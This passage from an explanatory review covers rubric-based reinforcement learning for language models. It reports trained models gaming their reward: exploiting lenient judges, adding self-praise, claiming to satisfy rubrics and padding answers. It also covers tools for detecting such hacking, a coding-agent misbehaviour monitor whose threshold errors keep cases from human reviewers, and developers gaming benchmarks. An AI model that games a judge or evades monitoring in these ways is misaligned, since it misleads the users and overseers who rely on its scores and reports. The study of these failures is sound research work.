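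Other rewards can fail in the opposite way, by occasionally giving a very high score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a case in which one group of answers always scores 1, while another usually scores 0 but occasionally scores much higher. Suppose the second group scores 2 one time in ten. At β = 1, the first group has an average weight of 2.7 and the second 1.6, so training favours the first. At β = 1/3, the weights are 20 and 41, so training favours the second. If the rare high scores are mistakes, the damage can far exceed anything in the theorem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) predicts that the type of penalty matters most when such rewards are plausible. A weighted rubric score can't exceed 1, which limits the problem but makes ceilings more likely.

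The theorem also describes the model that training would reach if it ran to the optimum. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study what happens before that point. Using a simplified model of training, they prove that wrong scores for answers the original model rarely writes have almost no effect at first. Excellent answers are often this rare, so mistakes about them may do little harm early on. The guarantee weakens exponentially as training continues, which would fit the late declines in *Chasing the Tail*.

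Before a model has learned to write the best answers, mistakes about mediocre ones can matter more. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best answer earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The model started out more likely to write the mediocre answer and settled on it for a long time. Wrongly scoring that answer −1 led the model straight to the best one. The researchers saw something similar when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. With half credit for each, the model sometimes learned only the easier instruction, whereas giving credit only for following both could lead it to learn both.

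Accuracy on pairs of answers therefore does not reliably predict how well a reward will train a model. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared each reward model's accuracy with the improvement it produced. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. It usually improved when they stopped counting errors in which the worse answer scored below the language model's current average. This fits the main idea of *Chasing the Tail*, because training moves a model away from low-scoring answers regardless of how they are ranked against each other.

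## How trained models gain score without gaining quality

In the longer runs of *Chasing the Tail*, the training judge's scores kept rising after the answers had begun to get worse. Two failures can cause this. In the first, the judge gives credit that the rubric doesn't justify. For example, it passes the criterion "Gives the bleeding rates on drug and placebo" when a summary gives only the 3% rate on the drug. In the second, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric omits something that matters. Because no criterion covers false claims, a summary could get full marks while claiming that the drug reduced deaths, which the trial never showed.

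A better judge can correct the first failure but not the second, because it would still apply the same rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Scale AI, tests for the first failure by having stronger judges regrade the same answers with the same rubric. It tests for the second by having those judges compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it.

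### Four training runs

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. They ran the training twice in each domain, once with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same. The three reference judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

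On the untrained model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 92.1% of criteria in both domains. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and its mistakes were mostly lenient. In science it wrongly passed 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly failed 4.4%.

In the medical run with the weak judge, the training judge's score kept rising until the end. The reference judges' score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The model's score on HealthBench, which neither set of judges graded, followed a similar pattern, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then falling to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 on HealthBench and stayed close to that.

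### How many of the new passes are wrong

The study's main measure is the exploitation rate. It covers only newly credited criteria, which the training judge passes at one checkpoint after failing them at the previous one, 25 training steps earlier. A new credit counts as wrong if all three reference judges reject it.

exploitation rate = Σ wᵢnᵢjᵢ / Σ wᵢnᵢ

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt. wᵢ is the criterion's weight, nᵢ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and jᵢ is 1 if all three reference judges reject it. Suppose the training judge newly credits a trial summary with the main result (weight 1.0), the side effects (0.7) and the page limit (0.3), and the reference judges all reject the side effects. The rate is 0.7 / 2.0, or 35%.

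| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Larger models did no better with the weak judge. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% in medicine and climbed about 25 points.

The rate can rise even if the model isn't learning to exploit its judge. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 10 new criteria by chance between any two checkpoints. If the model also makes 16 real improvements early in training, the rate is 10/26, or 38%. If it makes only 5 later, because fewer are left to make, the rate is 10/15, or 67%. But criteria passed by chance at one checkpoint often fail at another, so they would not keep raising the training judge's score. In both weak-judge runs, that score peaked at or near the end, well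 after the reference judges' score had, so wrong passes must have accumulated.

The 15% to 28% for the strong judge is harder to interpret, because it isn't clear which judges are right when they disagree. The researchers also compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per domain, using other models' answers. Macro-F1 was 80.2 and 80.1 for the strong training judge and between 79.4 and 81.3 for the reference judges, so there is little reason to side with the reference judges. The weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5, so its extra passes are more likely to be real mistakes.

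Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same divergence in newer models. Their study is only a partly independent check, because it also comes largely from Scale AI and used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. On HealthBench Hard, the score GPT-4o-mini gave Qwen3-8B rose to 72%, while the score Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it peaked at 31.2% near training step 240 and then declined. On the science test ResearchQA, the score from Sonnet fell 22 points from its peak.

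Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain the decline. If Sonnet always scored answers ten points too low, its curve would be ten points lower but would still rise whenever the answers improved. They concede that a judge whose errors change with the answers could produce the decline. For instance, a reference judge that penalized long answers would give lower scores as the answers got longer.

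### Three kinds of wrong credit

The runs in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* produced 53,447 wrong credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 compared the training judge's explanation with those of the reference judges and wrote a sentence describing what the training judge had failed to enforce. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into three types. The examples in the table apply the types to the trial summary.

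| Type | Share | Criterion | What the summary says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a requirement counts as the whole | 36.0% | "Gives the bleeding rates on drug and placebo" | "Serious bleeding occurred in 3% of patients on the drug." |
| The judge fills in what the answer never states | 34.6% | "Names serious bleeding as the main harm" | "Patients should have regular blood tests." |
| The judge accepts something merely related | 29.4% | "States that readmissions fell from 20% to 16%" | "Readmission was an important outcome of the trial." |

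In the most common subtype, which made up 32.9% of all cases, the criterion asked for two things and the answer supplied only one. In the second most common, at 21.1%, the answer was on topic but didn't make the required claim.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. The study concludes that these are general weaknesses of checking answers against rubrics, not weaknesses of one model. This is plausible, but GPT-5.4 was one of the reference judges, so every explanation of which judge was wrong comes from one side of the disagreement.

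*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder trick, in which answers earn high scores by including claims that they are correct or satisfy the rubric. The researchers regraded these answers by having a judge quote supporting text for each criterion. They removed the credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows which of a judge's many biases the model is exploiting or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding the biases themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, computes

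reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

where the clean score is an ordinary rubric score, and b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The four features were particular words, a warm closing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed layout. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of tasks, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct, which made eight runs.

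The model exploited the bonus in six of them, and the reward kept climbing while the clean score fell or levelled off. The researchers dated the onset of hacking by tracking the average gap between the reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers that had the feature. They counted hacking as having begun once both measures crossed a threshold. One pair of thresholds, for example, was a gap of 0.10, which means that a fifth of all answers collect the bonus, and the feature appearing in 20% of the top answers. Any such thresholds are arbitrary, so the researchers tried 12 pairs and took the most common date.

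The onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. To explain the differences, Wang and colleagues measured how closely each feature went together with good work during the first 60 steps:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in good answers / odds of the feature in the rest

An answer counts as good if its clean score is above 0.5. If 20% of good answers and 32% of the others praise themselves, the odds of self-praise are 0.20/0.80 for good answers and 0.32/0.68 for the others, which gives an odds ratio of 0.53. A ratio of 1 means the feature is unrelated to quality.

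| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each set of tasks, the model found features with higher ratios sooner, probably because training reinforces the whole answer, including parts that didn't raise its score. If good answers tend to end warmly, training for quality makes warm endings more common even without a bonus for them, and many answers soon qualify for the bonus. But training for quality makes self-praise rarer if it mostly appears in poor answers, so a bonus for it has fewer chances to take effect.

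The table supports one half of this explanation better than the other. It shows most clearly that the model was slow to find a feature that usually went with bad work. No ratio is much above 1, so the features that the model found early were roughly neutral. How common a feature is also matters. The two runs without hacking were the warm closing on VerInstruct and the fixed layout on HealthBench, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because those features are rare in such tasks.

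The ratios don't predict onsets across different tasks either. The researchers repeated the HealthBench run with particular words and the VerInstruct run with a fixed layout, using bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. With each bonus, the words had the lower ratio, yet the model found them more than 180 steps sooner than the layout.

A feature usually spread quickly once the model had found it. The fixed layout did not, probably because it was hard to produce. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

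Self-praise took the longest to find of the three features, and rewarding it hurt the model's HealthBench score the most. Training without a bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. With bonuses for the other two features, the score rose only slightly, to 43.2 and 44.4.

### Noticing it without a reference judge

Because CHERRL supplies the dates, researchers can use it to test tools for detecting reward hacking. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads a log of prompts, answers and total scores but cannot see the clean score. It compares early answers with late ones, looks for a feature that has become common, then searches the steps in between to find when that feature began to spread quickly.

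Over the six runs, the best version of the agent missed the reference dates by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them in the fixed-layout run, where the change was gradual. The best general coding agent missed by 198 steps. Two simpler monitors, which read a fixed sample of steps one at a time, reported nothing in three of the six runs. Comparing steps seems to be essential, since a friendly closing looks harmless in any single answer. All six runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted bias, whereas a real judge has many.

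The Scale AI study proposes a different signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge at all. At each checkpoint, the model sees the rubric and writes ten answers to each test prompt. The researchers then calculate how likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric:

gap = average of [ln p(answer without rubric) − ln p(answer with rubric)] / number of tokens

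If the log-probability per token averages −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4, and each token is on average about two thirds as likely without the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the model writes the same way without the rubric as it would with it.

The signal works because the quality of answers written with the rubric in view changes little during training. In medicine, the reference judges gave the untrained model 0.75 for these answers and 0.25 for its ordinary ones, and the score for answers written with the rubric in view stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training. In all four runs, the gap correlated with the reference judges' score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judges, the gap stopped closing midway through training, when real progress also stopped.

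Using the gap to decide when to stop training would have helped only a little in these runs. For the three model sizes trained with the weak medical judge, stopping at the training judge's peak lost 0.45 to 1.81 points out of 100 on the reference judges' score, while stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13.

Both tools address only the first failure. CHERRL's clean score and the reference judges' score are rubric scores, and the self-internalization gap measures how far the model has absorbed the rubric, including its omissions. With the strong medical judge, the gap kept narrowing until training ended.

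### When the rubric leaves something out

The model from that strong-judge run is the main evidence for the second failure. The three reference judges compared its answers to 500 medical prompts with those of the untrained model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

In the comparison without rubrics, each judge also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

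| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The overall change was in the same direction for all three judges. Using a stronger judge in training reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 after training with the weaker judge and by 0.95 with the stronger one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

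According to the study, this happens because the rubrics mostly reward an answer for what it includes. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Checks that something is present carried 90.2% of the weight, more than half of it on specific facts that the answer must state. Checks for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. A rubric writer can list what a good answer should contain, but can't foresee every way an answer might be misleading, rambling or wrong.

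Training changed the answers as expected from these weights. After training, the model met 42.5% of presence checks, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of absence checks, down from 51.6%. Presence checks therefore account for practically all of the gain in the rubric score. The largest increase, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers such as advice to consult a doctor, which a model can add to almost any medical answer.

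The researchers call this part of their evidence correlational. They didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance to see whether the damage disappeared, and they ran each configuration only once. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the same reversal to adding up separate verdicts.

The study repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24. The smaller drop is more likely due to answer length, which grew by a factor of 1.7 instead of almost 3, than to the better balance of HealthBench's rubrics. Presence checks have 76.1% of the weight in those rubrics, and the study describes the smaller drop as consistent with that balance, but the model never trained on the rubrics, and the judges who gave the ratings didn't see them.

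*ConRub-Med* (2026) comes closer to testing the cause. It trained medical models either with ordinary yes/no scoring or with a third verdict added that subtracts credit for incorrect content. Yes/no scoring led to higher training rewards (around 0.79 against 0.75), as expected without the deduction, but the models trained with it averaged lower on medical tests (49.26 against 51.51). This fits the idea that rubrics without penalties encourage models to add content, though the difference is small.

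Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that models can also get worse on qualities that the rubric covers. They split rubrics into dimensions and saw the total score rise during training while scores on some dimensions fell, because the model favoured the dimensions with the most criteria.

Longer rubrics don't necessarily catch what shorter ones miss. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested whether rubric scores fall when invented content is added to medical answers. On HealthBench, prompts with more criteria had fewer ties between the original and the altered answer. But when the two scores differed, the altered answer was more likely to outscore the original if the rubric was long.

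### Whether the answers really got worse

The 78.4% means that training lowered the quality of the answers only if judges without a rubric recognise quality, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

These judges had written criteria, but not the ones used in training. Their instructions described levels for each of the five qualities, such as "every sentence earns its place" for a 7 in conciseness, and required them to rate a long answer with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. The comparison is thus between a rubric that rewards inclusion and a general one that penalises length under both conciseness and relevance. In a plain average of the five ratings, conciseness alone would account for about three quarters of the net fall. But the judges chose their own overall ratings, so the actual influence of conciseness is unknown.

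The fall in correctness also depends on whether one counts wrong claims or measures their share. The instructions set a 5 for one or two wrong claims and a 3 for three or four. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 10 claims has one error and gets a 5, while an answer with 30 claims has three and gets a 3. Something similar may have happened here. As the model met more presence checks, its answers contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of false claims was uncorrelated with the number of checks met (−0.01). The lower rating isn't unreasonable, since three false statements can do a patient more harm than one, but it doesn't mean that the model had become more error-prone.

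Judges usually favour longer answers, a bias that would work against the untrained model, so the preference for that model is more convincing. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose the longer of two summaries in about 74% of the pairs they decided. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, when people had called a pair a tie but a judge picked a winner, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. But the bias varies by model. *Judging the Judges* found that three models favoured padded answers while Claude slightly disliked them. None of these results shows how a judge behaves when its instructions ask for brevity.

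Judges are also bad at noticing what an answer omits, which could favour a short one. Asking whether anything is missing gives a judge no text to check. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one planted error. Across eight judge designs, judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing (guessing would give 50%).

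It helped to list the facts established in the consultation and check the note for each one, much as a rubric of presence checks does. Even then, the better of two methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. The study concerns notes, not answers to patients, but the same weakness would matter for the trial summary. A judge without a rubric might give a higher score to a crisp half page that never mentions the bleeding, in which case the lower score from the judge with the rubric would be correct.

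The verdict can also depend on the judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the two judges that preferred the untrained model's medical answers when they saw no rubric both preferred the trained model's answers on writing tasks. But they disagreed on science, where they compared the same pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of clear decisions, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%.

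The evidence for a real decline is strongest in medicine, where it doesn't rest on such preferences alone. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports large losses on the criteria that physicians wrote for HealthBench. In one of its examples, the user needed to call an ambulance, but the trained model's answer, though complete, didn't mention this until 2,165 characters in. But language models applied the physicians' criteria too, and neither study asked clinicians to compare answers from before and after training.

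Experts in Goel and colleagues' study mostly preferred the trained model's research plans. In early experiments, rubric rewards had made the plans much longer, so the researchers let the model reason at any length but penalised final plans that exceeded a strict length limit. The experts' preference shows that training on rubrics can improve answers when their length is limited.

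## Score thresholds as targets for models and developers

The strict length limit on those research plans was a threshold. Plans lost reward for exceeding it even slightly, so the model had an incentive to write up to the limit and stop. That did no obvious harm, because the researchers wanted short plans. Other thresholds are more troublesome, and both models and developers aim for them.

### Four kinds of cut

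| Cut | Example | What changes at the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Between adjacent levels | Level 4 or level 5 on side effects | A quarter of the criterion's weight |
| Between "met" and "not met" | "Keeps to one page" | The criterion's whole weight |
| Pass mark on the total | The manager sends back every summary below 0.80 | Whether the board sees the summary |
| Release or ranking rule | The hospital buys the model with the highest average | Which company gets the contract |

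The threshold between two levels can matter a great deal when a decision depends on it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that rates misbehaviour by coding agents from 0 to 4. Staff mainly review the 3s and 4s. On 63 transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as borderline 3s, the monitor gave a 3 or higher 69% of the time and a 2 or higher 98.2% of the time. OpenAI also simulated new kinds of misbehaviour by removing a category's description from the monitor's instructions. The monitor then gave at least a 2 to 95% of the level 3 cases, but a 3 to fewer than half. Even though nobody was gaming the monitor, ordinary errors of one level were enough to keep many of these cases from human reviewers.

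Some release rules give developers a reason to want their models to score low. OpenAI adds safeguards when a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous area. In August 2026 it treated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in AI self-improvement. A developer that wanted to avoid the extra work would prefer its model to score just below the High threshold, though there is no evidence that OpenAI did this.

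### Why results gather just above a cut

The argument that thresholds distort results has three premises:

1. The payoff jumps at the cut.
2. Near the cut, raising the score costs less than raising the quality.
3. Whoever produces or grades the work can see the cut or infer it.

If all three hold, results should gather just above the cut, and some of them will be worse than their scores suggest.

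School exams provide the best evidence, because economists can count the scores on either side of a pass mark. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues studied New York's Regents exams, which are scored from 0 to 100. Pupils needed 65 in five subjects for a Regents diploma, and for some years 55 was enough for a lesser diploma. Teachers graded exams from their own schools, and between 2004 and 2010 they inflated more than 40% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just below a cutoff, or about 6% of all exams.

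These data fit the premise that people manipulate scores where crossing a threshold brings a benefit. Manipulation was common at 55 and 65 but slight at 75 and 85, thresholds that mattered only for some colleges and courses. But the person who changes a score need not be the one who benefits. School ratings and teachers' pay did not explain the pattern, and Dee and colleagues conclude that an important motive was to spare pupils the consequences of failing.

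A pass mark on the total score often creates no jump in the training reward. If the reward is a weighted sum, going from 0.79 to 0.81 raises it no more than going from 0.69 to 0.71, so the manager's 0.80 threshold has no effect on the model. The reward jumps at the individual criteria, where a change from "not met" to "met" adds the criterion's full weight. The threshold affects the model only if the reward itself is pass or fail, but it always matters to a developer who has to deliver summaries that pass.

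New York's reforms tested the premise that manipulation falls when it becomes harder. The state had required a second scoring of maths and science exams that scored from 60 to 64. In 2011 it told schools to stop re-scoring near misses, and manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 teachers from other schools took over the grading, and manipulation disappeared. The reforms had made it much harder for a sympathetic teacher to raise a pupil's score to 65, though a 65 was worth as much to the pupil as before.

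How much reward a model can get by naming a checklist item without discussing it depends on what the criterion requires. In the edit experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, doing this in medicine earned 32% as much reward as adding real content that nobody had requested. In science, where the criteria required things like a derivation, it earned no detectable reward, and 195 of 300 such edits left the reward unchanged.

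The graders were able to manipulate scores because they had the chart that converts exam points into the final score. Pupils never saw it, so they could not aim for exactly 65. A model in training is usually shown neither the rubric nor the cut, but training can still push its answers above the cut. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a run of 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, produced about 154,000 graded answers. Many of these fall on each side of common cuts, and the updates favour the ones above.

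Scores can cluster just above a cutoff without manipulation. Pupils who retake an exam after failing also cluster there, so Dee and colleagues used only first attempts. They also accounted for scores that were impossible on a given exam. Rubrics have impossible scores too. With weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, the only possible totals are 0, 0.15, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.85 and 1, so every summary that narrowly passes a threshold of 0.80 scores 0.85, whether or not anyone was aiming for it.

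### When meeting the target is the goal

A target is arguably harmless if meeting it is what people want. If the manager wants one page and every summary is just under a page, the threshold has worked.

The Regents results support this reply for some pupils and count against it for others. An inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by 9.8 points. The pass was valuable in itself to a pupil close to dropping out. For a stronger pupil, it was supposed to show a grasp of the material that later courses build on, and an inflated pass let the pupil move on without that grasp. The hospital's 0.80 is more like the stronger pupil's pass. The board wants a summary it can rely on, not just one that scores 0.80, and it may not find out that the summary was poor until patients bleed.

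A target can do harm even when every score is accurate. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied Chicago schools after two reforms that judged schools by how many pupils reached a proficiency standard. Reading and maths scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest. The middle pupils' gains may well reflect real learning rather than cheating, but the results suggest that moving the standard changes which pupils get the teachers' attention. A gate on a group of criteria has a similar effect in training, because it gives a large reward for the last missing fact and very little for the first.

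### Goodhart's law in four variants

These problems are known generally as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split the law into four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise. The examples in the table apply these mechanisms to the trial summaries.

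| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score tracks quality imperfectly, so the top scorers are partly lucky | The best-scoring of 50 similar summaries is one that the judge happened to overrate |
| Extremal | The link between score and quality breaks down far from ordinary cases | Summaries with more figures are usually better, but one with 60 figures is unreadable |
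| Causal | The measured feature goes with quality but doesn't produce it | Informative summaries tend to be long, so the model writes long ones |
| Adversarial | Someone works against the measure itself | A vendor finds out which judge the hospital uses and writes for that judge |

The length example comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The adversarial variant was not expected in that study because its models were too weak to have a strategy. The small models that learned to praise their own answers did so without a strategy, because the reward favored praise. A developer, however, can target a measure deliberately.

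*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional variant the easiest to beat, because statistical methods can correct for luck. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply once optimisation goes beyond the familiar range. A pass mark makes the regressional variant more harmful, because a little luck changes the outcome for scores near the mark.

### Eight tries at a pass mark

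Suppose a summary's true level is 3.4, the pass mark is 4, and the judge's scores vary around the true level with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the summary needs an error of at least 1.2 standard deviations to pass, which happens 11.5% of the time. With eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.115)⁸ = 0.62

The highest of the eight scores averages 4.1, even though the summary has not improved. The harm comes from discarding the seven lower scores, since averaging all eight would cut the chance of passing to about 0.03%. Re-scoring only the near misses, as New York did, has the same effect on a smaller scale. Even with honest graders, re-scoring a summary that fails the first time raises its overall chance of passing from 11.5% to 22%.

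The attempts must be independent, though. A judge that rereads the same text mostly repeats its verdicts, so submitting one summary eight times would gain much less. Eight new summaries, or eight versions of a model, give the judge more chances to err, but they also differ in quality. Suppose quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 and the judge's error has one of 0.4. The scores still have a standard deviation of 0.5 (0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5²), and the best of eight still averages 4.1. Its true level averages

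3.4 + 0.71 × (0.3² / 0.5²) = 3.66

so about a third of the apparent gain is real.

More attempts can also make things worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure too hard is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the measure is very far from the goal. In the first version of the example, with one true level and normal errors, extra attempts are useless but not harmful. If one draft in a hundred instead contains an invented benefit, deserves a 1 and gets a 5, while the rest are as before, the highest-scoring of a hundred drafts is one of these about 60% of the time, and the average quality of the selected draft is about 2.

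### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Developers have made repeated attempts of this kind on Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, which ranks models by votes. Users see two anonymous answers and pick the better one. This involves no rubric or judge model, but a rank is still a valuable threshold. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 models there before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the site's vision leaderboard. Google tested 10 on the main leaderboard. Companies did not have to publish the results. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

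How much this practice helps is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it but give a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the size of the gain depends on a spread between variants that the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in.

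In a real test, Singh and colleagues also entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine in between. LMArena correctly replies that the difference between the identical pair is noise, since their margins of error overlap. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes the better of two scores can gain four places from noise alone.

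LMArena's more interesting defence is that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. In a statement that The Decoder quotes, it calls using the tests to optimise for people's preferences "a positive thing". This repeats the harmless-target reply, which is partly right. Developers always choose among candidate models, and when the candidates really differ, some of the winner's lead is real. But the published score also includes the winner's luck, which a competitor with a single entry can't select for. LMArena partly concedes this. For companies that had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it planned to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

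The evidence of misleading conduct is stronger for the Llama 4 launch itself. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was customised for human preference, according to a statement on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025). In its launch text, which Willison also quotes, Meta credited a score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. That version ranked second, and The Decoder reported that it dropped to fifth when LMArena adjusted for length and formatting. The version that Meta released came 32nd, according to a user post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

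Despite its title, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one as experimental. But Meta did not mention that the result didn't apply to the downloadable model. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, as he was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Meta therefore advertised a score that its released model did not earn. It is much less clear how much the 27 private tests contributed to that score, because nobody outside Meta has published the results for the other versions.

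### Training for the test

A developer can also train a model on the kind of material a benchmark uses. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned one base model three times, with the same amount of training but a different share of Chatbot Arena data each time. They tested each version on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

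| Share of Arena data | Wins against Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena objects that the experiment used a fixed set of prompts and a model as judge, unlike the Arena. This difference weakens the claim about the Arena's ranking but makes the experiment more relevant to language-model judges. Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the models had overfitted to the Arena. The models may instead have got better at answering the sort of request people make in a chat, which a multiple-choice test wouldn't measure. Repeated prompts may also explain some of the advantage, since 7.3% of the Arena prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it has no independent measure of how good the chat answers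 were.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a model on checklists like HealthBench's and also scored it on physicians' criteria. The model's HealthBench score rose while its score on the physicians' criteria fell, mostly early in training. In a repeat of the training, the latter score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps and ended at 23.8. Shan and Shao describe this kind of failure as overfitting to a single fixed rubric. A company that published only the HealthBench score could report progress without saying anything false. However, the researchers trained the model this way on purpose, so the experiment shows the effect of such training but is not evidence that any company has done it.

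Changing the prompt is easier than training the model. When Huang and colleagues raised GPT-5's score for restraint by telling it to listen, that was an ordinary improvement, because the instruction asked for the quality the score was meant to measure. It becomes gaming if a developer tries many instructions and keeps whichever one the judge scores highest, without checking whether users are better off. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, since both produce a new instruction and a higher score. Testing the new instruction with a different judge or a group of users can help, because a gain that depends on how one judge scores should mostly disappear.

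### HealthBench's length penalty

Asking for longer answers is one of the simplest changes of this kind, and OpenAI has measured how much it helps on HealthBench. It ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line to the relationship between length and score. Since the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI has used that line to adjust the scores it publishes:

adjusted score = score − k × (length − 2,000) / 500

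Length is the average number of characters in a response, and k is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 3.92 for HealthBench Hard, 1.47 for HealthBench Professional and 0.20 for the consensus criteria. Hicks and colleagues (2026) describe the full procedure in their paper on HealthBench Professional.

OpenAI says it made the change because a longer answer has more chances to meet criteria with positive points, so a developer could raise its score without making the answers safer or more useful. It also says needless length makes an answer less useful to patients and clinicians. The adjustment changed the ranking of OpenAI's own models on HealthBench.

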